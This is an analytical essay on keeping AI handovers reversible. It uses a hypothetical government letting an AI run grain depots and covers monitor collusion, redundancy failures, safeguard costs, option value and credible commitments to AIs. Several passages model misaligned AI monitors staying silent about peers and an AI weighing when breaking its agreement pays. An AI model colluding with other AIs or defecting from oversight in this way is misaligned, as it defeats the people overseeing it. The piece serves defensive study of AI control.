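Using some AIs to watch others adds a danger that grows with time. Mohseni models a population of AI variants that compete for resources, in which variants that keep more resources spread faster. Aligned variants leave people a share of what they control, and misaligned ones leave nothing. Monitors catch some of the misaligned variants and take part of their resources away. The symbols are:

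- x, the share of resources that an aligned variant leaves to people;
- σ, the fraction of its resources that a misaligned variant loses if the monitors catch it;
- q, the probability that they catch it when every monitor is aligned;
- z, the share of the population that is misaligned.

An aligned variant keeps 1 − x of its resources. If the monitors come from outside the population, a misaligned variant keeps 1 − σq on average. Misaligned variants therefore spread only if the expected penalty, σq, is smaller than x, the share of resources lost to honesty.

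If the monitors come from the same population, a fraction z of them is misaligned and reports nothing. The chance of detection falls to q(1 − z), and the misaligned share changes at the rate

dz/dt = z(1 − z)[x − σq(1 − z)]

The term in square brackets is negative while z is small, so misaligned variants die out. It turns positive once z passes

1 − x/(σq)

and from then on they take over. Suppose that aligned variants leave people 20% of their resources (x = 0.2), that a variant the monitors catch loses 80% (σ = 0.8), and that the monitors catch half (q = 0.5). The expected penalty is 0.4, and the tipping point is 1 − 0.2/0.4, or 50%. If 30% of variants are misaligned, the penalty is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, which exceeds 0.2, and their share shrinks. If 60% are, the penalty is only 0.16 and their share grows.

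If the monitors catch 30% instead of 50%, the tipping point falls from 50% to about 17%. If they catch only 25%, it falls to zero, and even a single misaligned variant can spread. Perfect detection and total confiscation would raise it only to 80%. Outside monitors who still catch half have no tipping point, because the penalty they impose stays at 0.4 however many variants are misaligned. Mohseni therefore advises drawing monitors from outside the population they watch.

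In this model, several AI operators would offer little protection if only one of them were well aligned. What one AI gives to people also satisfies the others that care about people, so each would rather let another give. The AI that gives most then grows most slowly. Mohseni proves that if any AI with resources cares too little, people's share eventually falls to or below the level that restores their pre-AI standard of living. He also warns that copies of one AI model, or AIs that one developer runs, may bargain as a single party.

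These results depend on the assumption that variants grow in proportion to what they keep. A ministry would weaken that link by awarding depots to operators based on inspection results, and strengthen it by awarding them to the lowest bidder. The model may also understate the harm from misaligned monitors, because its misaligned monitors only stay silent. Real ones could accuse honest AIs, and aligned variants would then lose resources too.

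The depots should therefore keep some checkers who are not AIs, or at least not successors or copies of the AIs they check. These checkers don't need to be as capable as the AIs, since a clerk with a scale can establish that a silo is half empty. The government can use the condition σq > x to work out how often checks must catch a shortfall and how much an operator should lose when they do.

### Sagan's objection

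Some redundancy makes a system more dangerous. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied accidents with nuclear weapons, argued this in a 2004 article, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, which gave three reasons why more guards might not make nuclear sites more secure.

Extra parts can cause failures of their own. In 1966 a nuclear reactor near Detroit partly melted after metal plates added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the coolant. Each extra bodyguard is another possible traitor, and in 1984 two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards murdered her. A government that gives a second and a third AI access to its depots takes on the same risk. If there is an independent 20% chance that each AI would break the terms, there is a 49% chance that at least one of the three would and a 0.8% chance that all three would. The extra AIs are worth adding if each can reach only its own depots,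 but not if a single AI that breaks the terms could reach them all.

People also work less hard when they know others are checking. Suppose one inspection team takes 18 days on average to notice a violation. Three independent teams working equally hard would take six. If each team put in only a quarter of that effort, relying on the other two, they would take 24 days, longer than the single team would.

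Sagan's remaining reason is overcompensation, which means taking more risk because a backup exists. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers had found damage to the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Managers kept flying, partly because each joint had a second ring. Both rings in one joint failed when Challenger launched on a cold January morning.

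A government could easily make this mistake with its depots. It builds 30 reserves, which raises the time to the point of no return to 45 days, so it hands the AI 30 more depots. The AI now holds 70, the point of no return is 130, and the time is back to 30 days, which seems as safe as before. But if the AI can disable the reserves, N is really 100 and the time is 15 days. The ministers' decision and the trained crews' response take 25 days, so the government could not reverse a violation even if it noticed at once. It would have been safer with no reserves and 40 depots in the AI's hands, which would have left it 30 days.

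Researchers who study organisations with very good safety records reply that redundancy can work well. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, who observed flight operations on American aircraft carriers in the 1980s, described crews whose duties overlapped and who constantly checked one another's work. Those crews trained together every day, and everyone on deck could see a mistake and its consequences. Staff at reserve depots that nobody uses, and inspectors who rarely find anything, get much less practice.

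Several of the problems Sagan describes have fairly ordinary remedies. Each inspection team can report separately, without seeing what the others found, and its budget can depend on how many planted errors it catches. Each reserve operator can hold keys only to its own depots. Reserves can ship grain to real customers every week, so people notice quickly if a reserve stops working.

Overcompensation is harder to prevent because the government wants to use the reserves the country has paid for. The agreement could count only reserves that have passed an unannounced drill with the AI and its suppliers cut off, and count each of those as half a depot. Thirty reserves would then allow the AI 15 more depots instead of 30. If the reserves worked, the time to no return would be (130 − 55)/2, or about 37 days. If they all failed, it would be 22 days, three fewer than the crews and ministers need.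 To have a day to spare if every reserve failed, the government could not let the AI hold more than 48 depots, however many reserves the country had.

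## What reversibility costs and how much of it to buy

How much reversibility a government should buy depends on what each measure costs and how much time it adds. Suppose that letting the AI run 40 depots with no safeguards is worth 100 units a year, and that the four kinds of measure have these yearly costs, all invented:

- 8 for a fallback, with crews who can take the depots back in 15 days instead of 60
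- 12 for redundancy, with 30 reserve depots under other operators
- 15 for staging, with the AI holding 10 depots instead of 40
- 20 for a cap, with locks that hold the AI to one new depot a day instead of two

The table adds up the costs and applies the formula for the tolerable detection time to each design.

| Measures | Cost a year | Tolerable detection time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −40 days |
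| Redundancy | 12 | −25 days |
| Staging | 15 | −25 days |
| Cap | 20 | −10 days |
| Fallback | 8 | 5 days |
| Fallback and redundancy | 20 | 20 days |
| Fallback and cap | 28 | 35 days |
| Fallback, redundancy and cap | 40 | 65 days |
| All four | 55 | 95 days |

If inspectors take 18 days to notice a violation, the country gives up the least by combining the fallback with redundancy. This leaves it 80 of the 100 units, with two days to spare. Using staging instead of redundancy would give the same 20 days but use up 3 more units. Without the fallback, the government would need both redundancy and the cap, and would give up 32 units.

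Real costs would not simply add up. For example, crews who train to take depots back could also staff the reserves, so the two measures might cost less together than separately.

### Which measures strengthen each other

The fallback adds 45 days to any design because it shortens the recovery time, which the formula subtracts at the end. The other three measures change the time to no return, (N − H)/r. Redundancy and staging each put 30 more depots between the AI and the point of no return, which adds 15 days if the AI takes two depots a day and 30 days if it takes one. The cap doubles the time to no return, so it adds 30 days when the AI is 60 depots short of that point and 60 days when it is 120 short. Used separately, redundancy, staging and the cap would add 15, 15 and 30 days, or 60 in all, but together they add 90.

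The cap is therefore worth most to a government that already has reserves or a small first stage. Losing it also does the most damage. If the AI gets round the locks, the design with all four measures drops from 95 days to 35, compared with 65 if the reserves fail and 50 if the crews turn out to need 60 days after all.

### When better monitoring is the cheaper choice

If detection took four days instead of 18, the fallback alone would be enough, because it tolerates a delay of five days. The government could then do without the reserves, so faster monitoring is worth buying if it costs less than 12 units a year. Faster monitoring has no value for a government that has none of the four measures.

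Those figures treat detection times as fixed. If the times are only averages, the fallback with redundancy and 18-day detection is too late 33% of the time, and the fallback alone with four-day detection is too late 29% of the time. The two designs are still about equal, but neither is very safe. Adding the faster monitoring to the fallback and the reserves would cut the risk to 0.7%, while adding the cap instead would cut it only to 2.7%. A government that wants a risk that low should be willing to pay more than 12 for the monitoring, and even more than the 20 that the cap costs.

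### If the AI can speed up

All these figures are based on a constant gain rate. Suppose instead that the rate doubles every ten days and that the cap only halves the rate at the start.

| Measures | Tolerable detection time, constant rate | If the rate doubles every ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 5 days | −9 days |
| Fallback and redundancy | 20 days | −5 days |
| Fallback and cap | 35 days | −1 day |
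| Fallback, redundancy and cap | 65 days | 4 days |
| All four | 95 days | 7 days |

Even with all four measures, the government would pay 55 units a year for an agreement that fails, because the inspectors need 11 more days than they have. It could close the gap by cutting recovery from 15 days to four, since each day cut from recovery gives the inspectors one more day, however fast the AI grows.

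A cheaper solution is a cap that holds the AI to at most one depot a day throughout the violation. The constant-rate column then applies again, and the fallback with the cap is enough, at a cost of 28 units. That is only 8 more than the cheapest design for an AI that cannot speed up. A government that doesn't know whether its AI can speed up should probably pay the difference, provided the locks would hold.

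### How much risk to leave

The cheapest sufficient design may still leave a large risk, and the government has to decide how much of that risk to pay to remove. Suppose that an irreversible violation would cause a loss of 1,000 units, equal to ten years of the AI's full benefit, and that the gain rate is constant. The expected loss each year is 1,000 times the chance that the AI breaks the terms that year, times the chance that inspectors notice too late. The table adds that loss to the cost of each design, assuming that inspectors take 18 days on average to detect a violation.

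| Measures | 1% chance of a violation | 5% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 50 | 200 |
| Fallback | 16 | 46 | 159 |
| Fallback and redundancy | 23 | 36 | 86 |
| Fallback and cap | 29 | 35 | 57 |
| Fallback, redundancy and cap | 40 | 41 | 45 |
| All four | 55 | 55 | 56 |

If a violation is very unlikely, the best design by this measure has no safeguards. At a 5% chance, the fallback with the cap is narrowly best, and at 20% it is worth adding the reserves. But nobody knows the chance of a violation, and buying too little can lose much more than buying too much. A government that buys the fallback, redundancy and the cap wastes about 30 units a year if the true chance is 1%, while one that buys nothing loses about 155 if the true chance is 20%.

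The results depend only on the chance of a violation multiplied by the loss. If losing control of the depots meant a loss of 10,000 units, a 0.5% chance would justify the same safeguards as a 5% chance does here. The table also assigns no loss to violations that people reverse in time, which slightly favours the safeguards.

### The value of keeping a choice open

The calculation so far assumes that the government learns nothing over time. Economists showed in 1974 that a decision-maker who expects to learn more should be slower to do something irreversible, even one who does not mind risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the development of natural land. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the case of public forest in the path of a ring road around Paris. A planner who replaces the uncertain future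 benefits with their average will build the road too often, because this ignores the chance to find out later what the forest is worth while it is still standing.

Economists call what the planner overlooks the option value, or quasi-option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, defines it as

E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

where A and B are the later benefits of developing and of preserving, and E means the average over what might turn out to be true. The first term is the value of choosing after the uncertainty is gone, and the second is the value of choosing now. The difference is never negative. It is positive only if the decision-maker will both learn something and still be free to act on it.

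Here is a version for the depots, with two periods. A full handover pays 100 in each period, but if the AI breaks the terms, the second period costs 1,000 instead. A limited first step pays only 60, so it is more restrictive than the staging in the cost table, but it reveals whether the AI would break the terms. If it would, the government stops and gets nothing in the second period. Otherwise it hands over the rest and gets 100. If p is the chance that the AI would break the terms, the two plans are worth

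Full handover: 100 + 100(1 − p) − 1,000p = 200 − 1,100p

Limited first step: 60 + 100(1 − p) = 160 − 100p

The limited step is better when 1,000p is more than 40, or when p is above 4%. The government gives up 40 in the first period to avoid a loss of 1,000.

At p = 5%, the full handover is worth 145 and the limited step 155. A government that ignored what it would learn from the limited step would value that step at only 105, because it would expect to hand over the other depots knowing no more than before. The 50 units it left out are the option value, and without them it would choose the full handover by mistake.

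If the first step reveals nothing and the government then hands over everything anyway, it has lost 40. If the step exposes only a share s of the AIs that would break the terms, it is worth taking when p × s is above 4%. If half of those AIs are patient violators, the threshold for p rises from 4% to 8%.

What a step reveals can also go out of date. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models when to pause AI development for safety research. In its model, safety knowledge keeps a fraction e^(−dΔF) of its value when capability rises by ΔF, where d measures how badly the knowledge transfers. With d = ln 2, half survives each unit of progress. If the government replaces the depot AI with a more capable one after the first year, and only half of what the government learned still applies, the threshold again doubles to 8%.

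### Whether to wait or take a small step

Arrow and Fisher's planner learns by waiting, but a government may learn little about an AI it never uses. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call these two cases independent and dependent learning. Oil off the California coast is an example of dependent learning, because a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil. If only development yields the information, the case for some development is stronger.

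Fisher and Hanemann thought that independent learning was more common in environmental decisions, since biologists can study a forest's plants without cutting it down. Both kinds apply to AI. Researchers can test a model in a laboratory, but a government finds out how its managers and suppliers cope with an AI only by letting it run a few depots. Fisher and Hanemann add that the right amount of development depends on how much is needed to get the information. If a government would learn nearly as much from ten village depots as from forty, ten is enough. But it would learn very little about what matters most from village depots if the AI would behave differently only once it had the port silos.

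A similar choice faces firms that buy AI. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, written by a venture investor, compares deploying a system now, running a pilot, and waiting a year to see how good the next systems are. Suppose a system costs 120 to install and earns 100 a year today, while next year's systems will earn either 100 or 300 with equal chances. A payment next year counts 0.9 as much as one today. If the installed system can capture a fifth of any improvement, deploying now is worth

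−120 + 100 + 0.9 × (100 + 0.2 × 100) = 88

Waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × (300 − 120) = 81, since the firm installs only if the better system arrives. A pilot that costs 10 and makes the firm a fifth better at using AI is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × (360 − 120) − 10 = 98, which is more than waiting. But if the installed system could gain half of the improvement, deploying now would be worth 115, more than either.

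Tewari's model is about obsolescence and doesn't include violations, but it shows that some of what a government spends on reversibility has a second use. A government with its own crews, keys and supplier accounts can also replace this year's AI with a better one. Part of the 8 units for the fallback would pay for that freedom, so the cost table somewhat overstates the cost of guarding against violations.

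The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, found few estimates of how large option value is in practice. In a study of Costa Rican forests, uncertainty justified more conservation, but it mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as what the forests were worth to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the chance to learn for another year before committing was worth more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. With so few studies, the depot government would have to make its own estimate.

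### What people forgo by going slowly

A country that hands over its food depots a few years late loses some money, but delaying other uses of AI could lead to more deaths. Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. That is about 62 million deaths a year, but nobody knows how many a superintelligence would prevent or how soon.

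Bostrom begins with a choice between launching a superintelligence now and never. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If a successful launch kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases their life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. This is a result about life expectancy under those assumptions, and it is sensitive to them. If people discount future years at 3%, the middle rate in Bostrom's later models, the same comparison gives a threshold of about 44%, because most of the 1,400 years are too far away to count for much.

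The more useful question is how long to wait. Suppose that people face a yearly risk of death of 1/40 until the launch, and that safety research steadily lowers x. Waiting a little longer raises life expectancy if x is falling each year by more than

(1 − x)/40 − 1/1,400

The first term is the chance of dying during the year multiplied by the chance that the launch would have gone well. The second is a small correction for the year lived while waiting. If the risk of the launch going badly is 20%, waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers that risk by more than about 1.9 percentage points. If the risk is only 5%, the year has to lower it by about 2.3 points, which is almost half of it. In Bostrom's models, waiting is therefore seldom worthwhile when the risk is already low, and it does little good when research makes hardly any progress.

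Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can work on it directly. He assumes a burst of a few weeks or months, then perhaps a year of fast progress, then several slower years. In many of his scenarios it is best to move quickly until the system is ready and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. When he adds safety tests, the best plan is a rule to launch sooner if the tests go well and later if they fail, rather than a fixed date. The rule helps only if the people in charge obey it. A staged handover has the same structure, with drills and stock counts instead of safety tests.

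### The case for paying

Bostrom deliberately counts only people who are alive now. He notes that his earlier work found that very long delays can be right if future generations count too, because a catastrophe would take away everything they might have had. He also says his results do not by themselves imply any policy. Someone who cares about future people can accept his arithmetic and still want to wait longer.

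Scher and colleagues, who drafted a treaty against superintelligence, reach the opposite conclusion about delay. They concede that their halt would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets through inspections and hurt industry and financial markets. They would accept all of that because many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%. Other industries, such as nuclear power, take stringent precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. Their argument depends on that estimate and on their view that nobody is on course to solve the alignment problem in time, so it will not persuade a reader who thinks the risk is 0.1%.

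Reversibility requires much less than a halt, and it need not delay most of the benefits. An AI could design a drug while people keep control of the laboratory, the trials and the factory. A mistake in the design would be serious, but people could withdraw the drug. The choice is harder when the benefit comes from giving the AI control, as when it schedules lorries or balances an electricity grid faster than anyone could check. A government then has to choose between speed and the ability to take control back. Keeping that ability would delay the benefit temporarily but guard against a permanent loss of control.

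### Rivals who skip the safeguards

Competition makes the cost of safeguards harder to bear. Suppose two regions start with equal shares of the grain trade, and each region's trade grows by 1% a year for every 10 units its AI earns after the cost of safeguards. A region with no safeguards earns 100 units and grows by 10% a year. A region that pays 20 units for the fallback and redundancy grows by 8%. After 20 years, if nothing has gone wrong, the region with safeguards has 41% of the trade. If it had bought all four measures, it would have 26%.

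A region that bears its own losses still has a reason to be careful. If an irreversible violation would cause a loss of 1,000 units, the fallback and redundancy are worth having once the yearly chance of a violation passes about 3%. If the region bears only a tenth of that loss, because its neighbours or the national government would bear the rest, the threshold rises to about 30%. Between those thresholds, skipping the safeguards makes sense for the region but is bad for everyone else, so rules that apply to every region would do more than persuasion.

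Rules do not reach rivals abroad so easily. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped developing AI alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but enforced the halt nowhere else, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Bostrom lists other ways in which a pause could backfire:

- Work could move to less careful groups or into secret military projects.
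- Some parties to an international pause could cheat while others comply.
- Computing power could pile up during the pause, so that AI advances in a dangerous leap when it ends.
- A pause that comes too early could make people unwilling to pause again when it would help.

These warnings concern pauses, and they apply less to measures that let an AI keep working. Trained crews and reserve grain are useful in any flood, strike or cyberattack, so a country recovers some of their cost whatever its rivals do. This fallback is also the cheapest measure in the example, at 8 units. A cap or a small first stage is much harder to justify when rivals are competing, because in an ordinary year it does almost nothing except reduce what the AI can do. Competition is therefore another reason for a government with a small budget to start with the crews.

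### What the AI can count on

Safeguards also carry a risk for the AI, because trained crews make it easier for the government to dismiss an AI that has kept every term. In the staged handover with trained crews and no locks, keeping the terms was worth 344 units to the AI at its first decision, and breaking them was worth 329. Both values assume that the government would never end the agreement without cause. If there is a 5% chance each year that it does, keeping the terms is worth only about 221, and the AI does better by breaking them in the first year.

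If an independent trustee guaranteed the AI a payment of about 350 units whenever the government ended the agreement without cause, keeping the terms would again be worth slightly more to the AI than breaking them. The government would also be less tempted to end the agreement.

*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) describes an AI's incentive to comply as the expected value of its best way of complying minus that of its best way of not complying. Credible promises raise the first value, and safeguards lower the second. When the AI has 40 depots and only the crews stand in its way, breaking the terms is worth 757 units to it. Adding the locks lowers that to 143. The locks cost the government 20 units a year and reduce what it must offer the AI by more than 600, so safeguards and promises work best together.

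But the AI has to believe the promises. A developer controls most of what an AI sees, and developers routinely test their models with false situations. No law protects an AI from fraud. *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems*, a rough proposal from the research organisation Forethought, suggests that a company reserve a pair of special markers for statements that it promises are true. The company could lie between the markers only in text that a model reads early in its training and in some tests of models that know not to trust them. Only a few authorised staff could use the markers, filters would remove them from everybody else's messages, and an officer would review the records every quarter. The company would also save the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the models it deploys, so that it could later compensate any it had wronged.

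The depot government would need something similar, because its own safeguards give the AI reason to distrust it. Inspectors plant false stock records and cut depots off without warning. After a few years of this, the AI might reasonably mistake a real offer from the ministry for another test. The ministry could set aside one channel that inspectors never use in drills, and publish a record of every promise it makes there.

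Close control leaves an AI little chance to check whether an offer is real. Nardo distinguishes tight deployments, in which people filter, rewrite and monitor everything the AI reads and writes, from loose ones, in which it can browse the internet and speak to people directly. In a loose deployment, the developer would struggle to fake all the evidence needed to support a false promise, but would also find the AI harder to monitor. Nardo thinks that an AI's ability to check offers should have only a minor influence on how tightly people control it. Still, the 12-unit comparison leaves out the fact that monitoring makes offers harder to check. For the depots, a narrow exception might be enough, such as letting the AI look up the escrow account directly with the bank that holds it.

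Two commenters on Nardo's proposal objected to offering an AI guarantees. Stephen Fowler argued that researchers who feel obliged to an AI give it one more way to manipulate them. Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir argued that a sufficiently advanced AI will always gain far more by breaking a deal than people could offer it. Nardo replied that the proposal is for AIs that could not yet win a conflict outright. That reply is weaker for a long handover, unless the safeguards improve as fast as the AI does.

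The form of the guarantee matters as much as its size. Nardo would not let AIs control large resources until the world is much safer, but would make small, harmless payments early, such as a $100 donation to a charity that the AI chooses, to show that people keep their word. Using more depots as the guarantee would not be worthwhile, because ten extra depots would shorten the tolerable detection time by five days, and the cheapest design in the cost table has only two days to spare.
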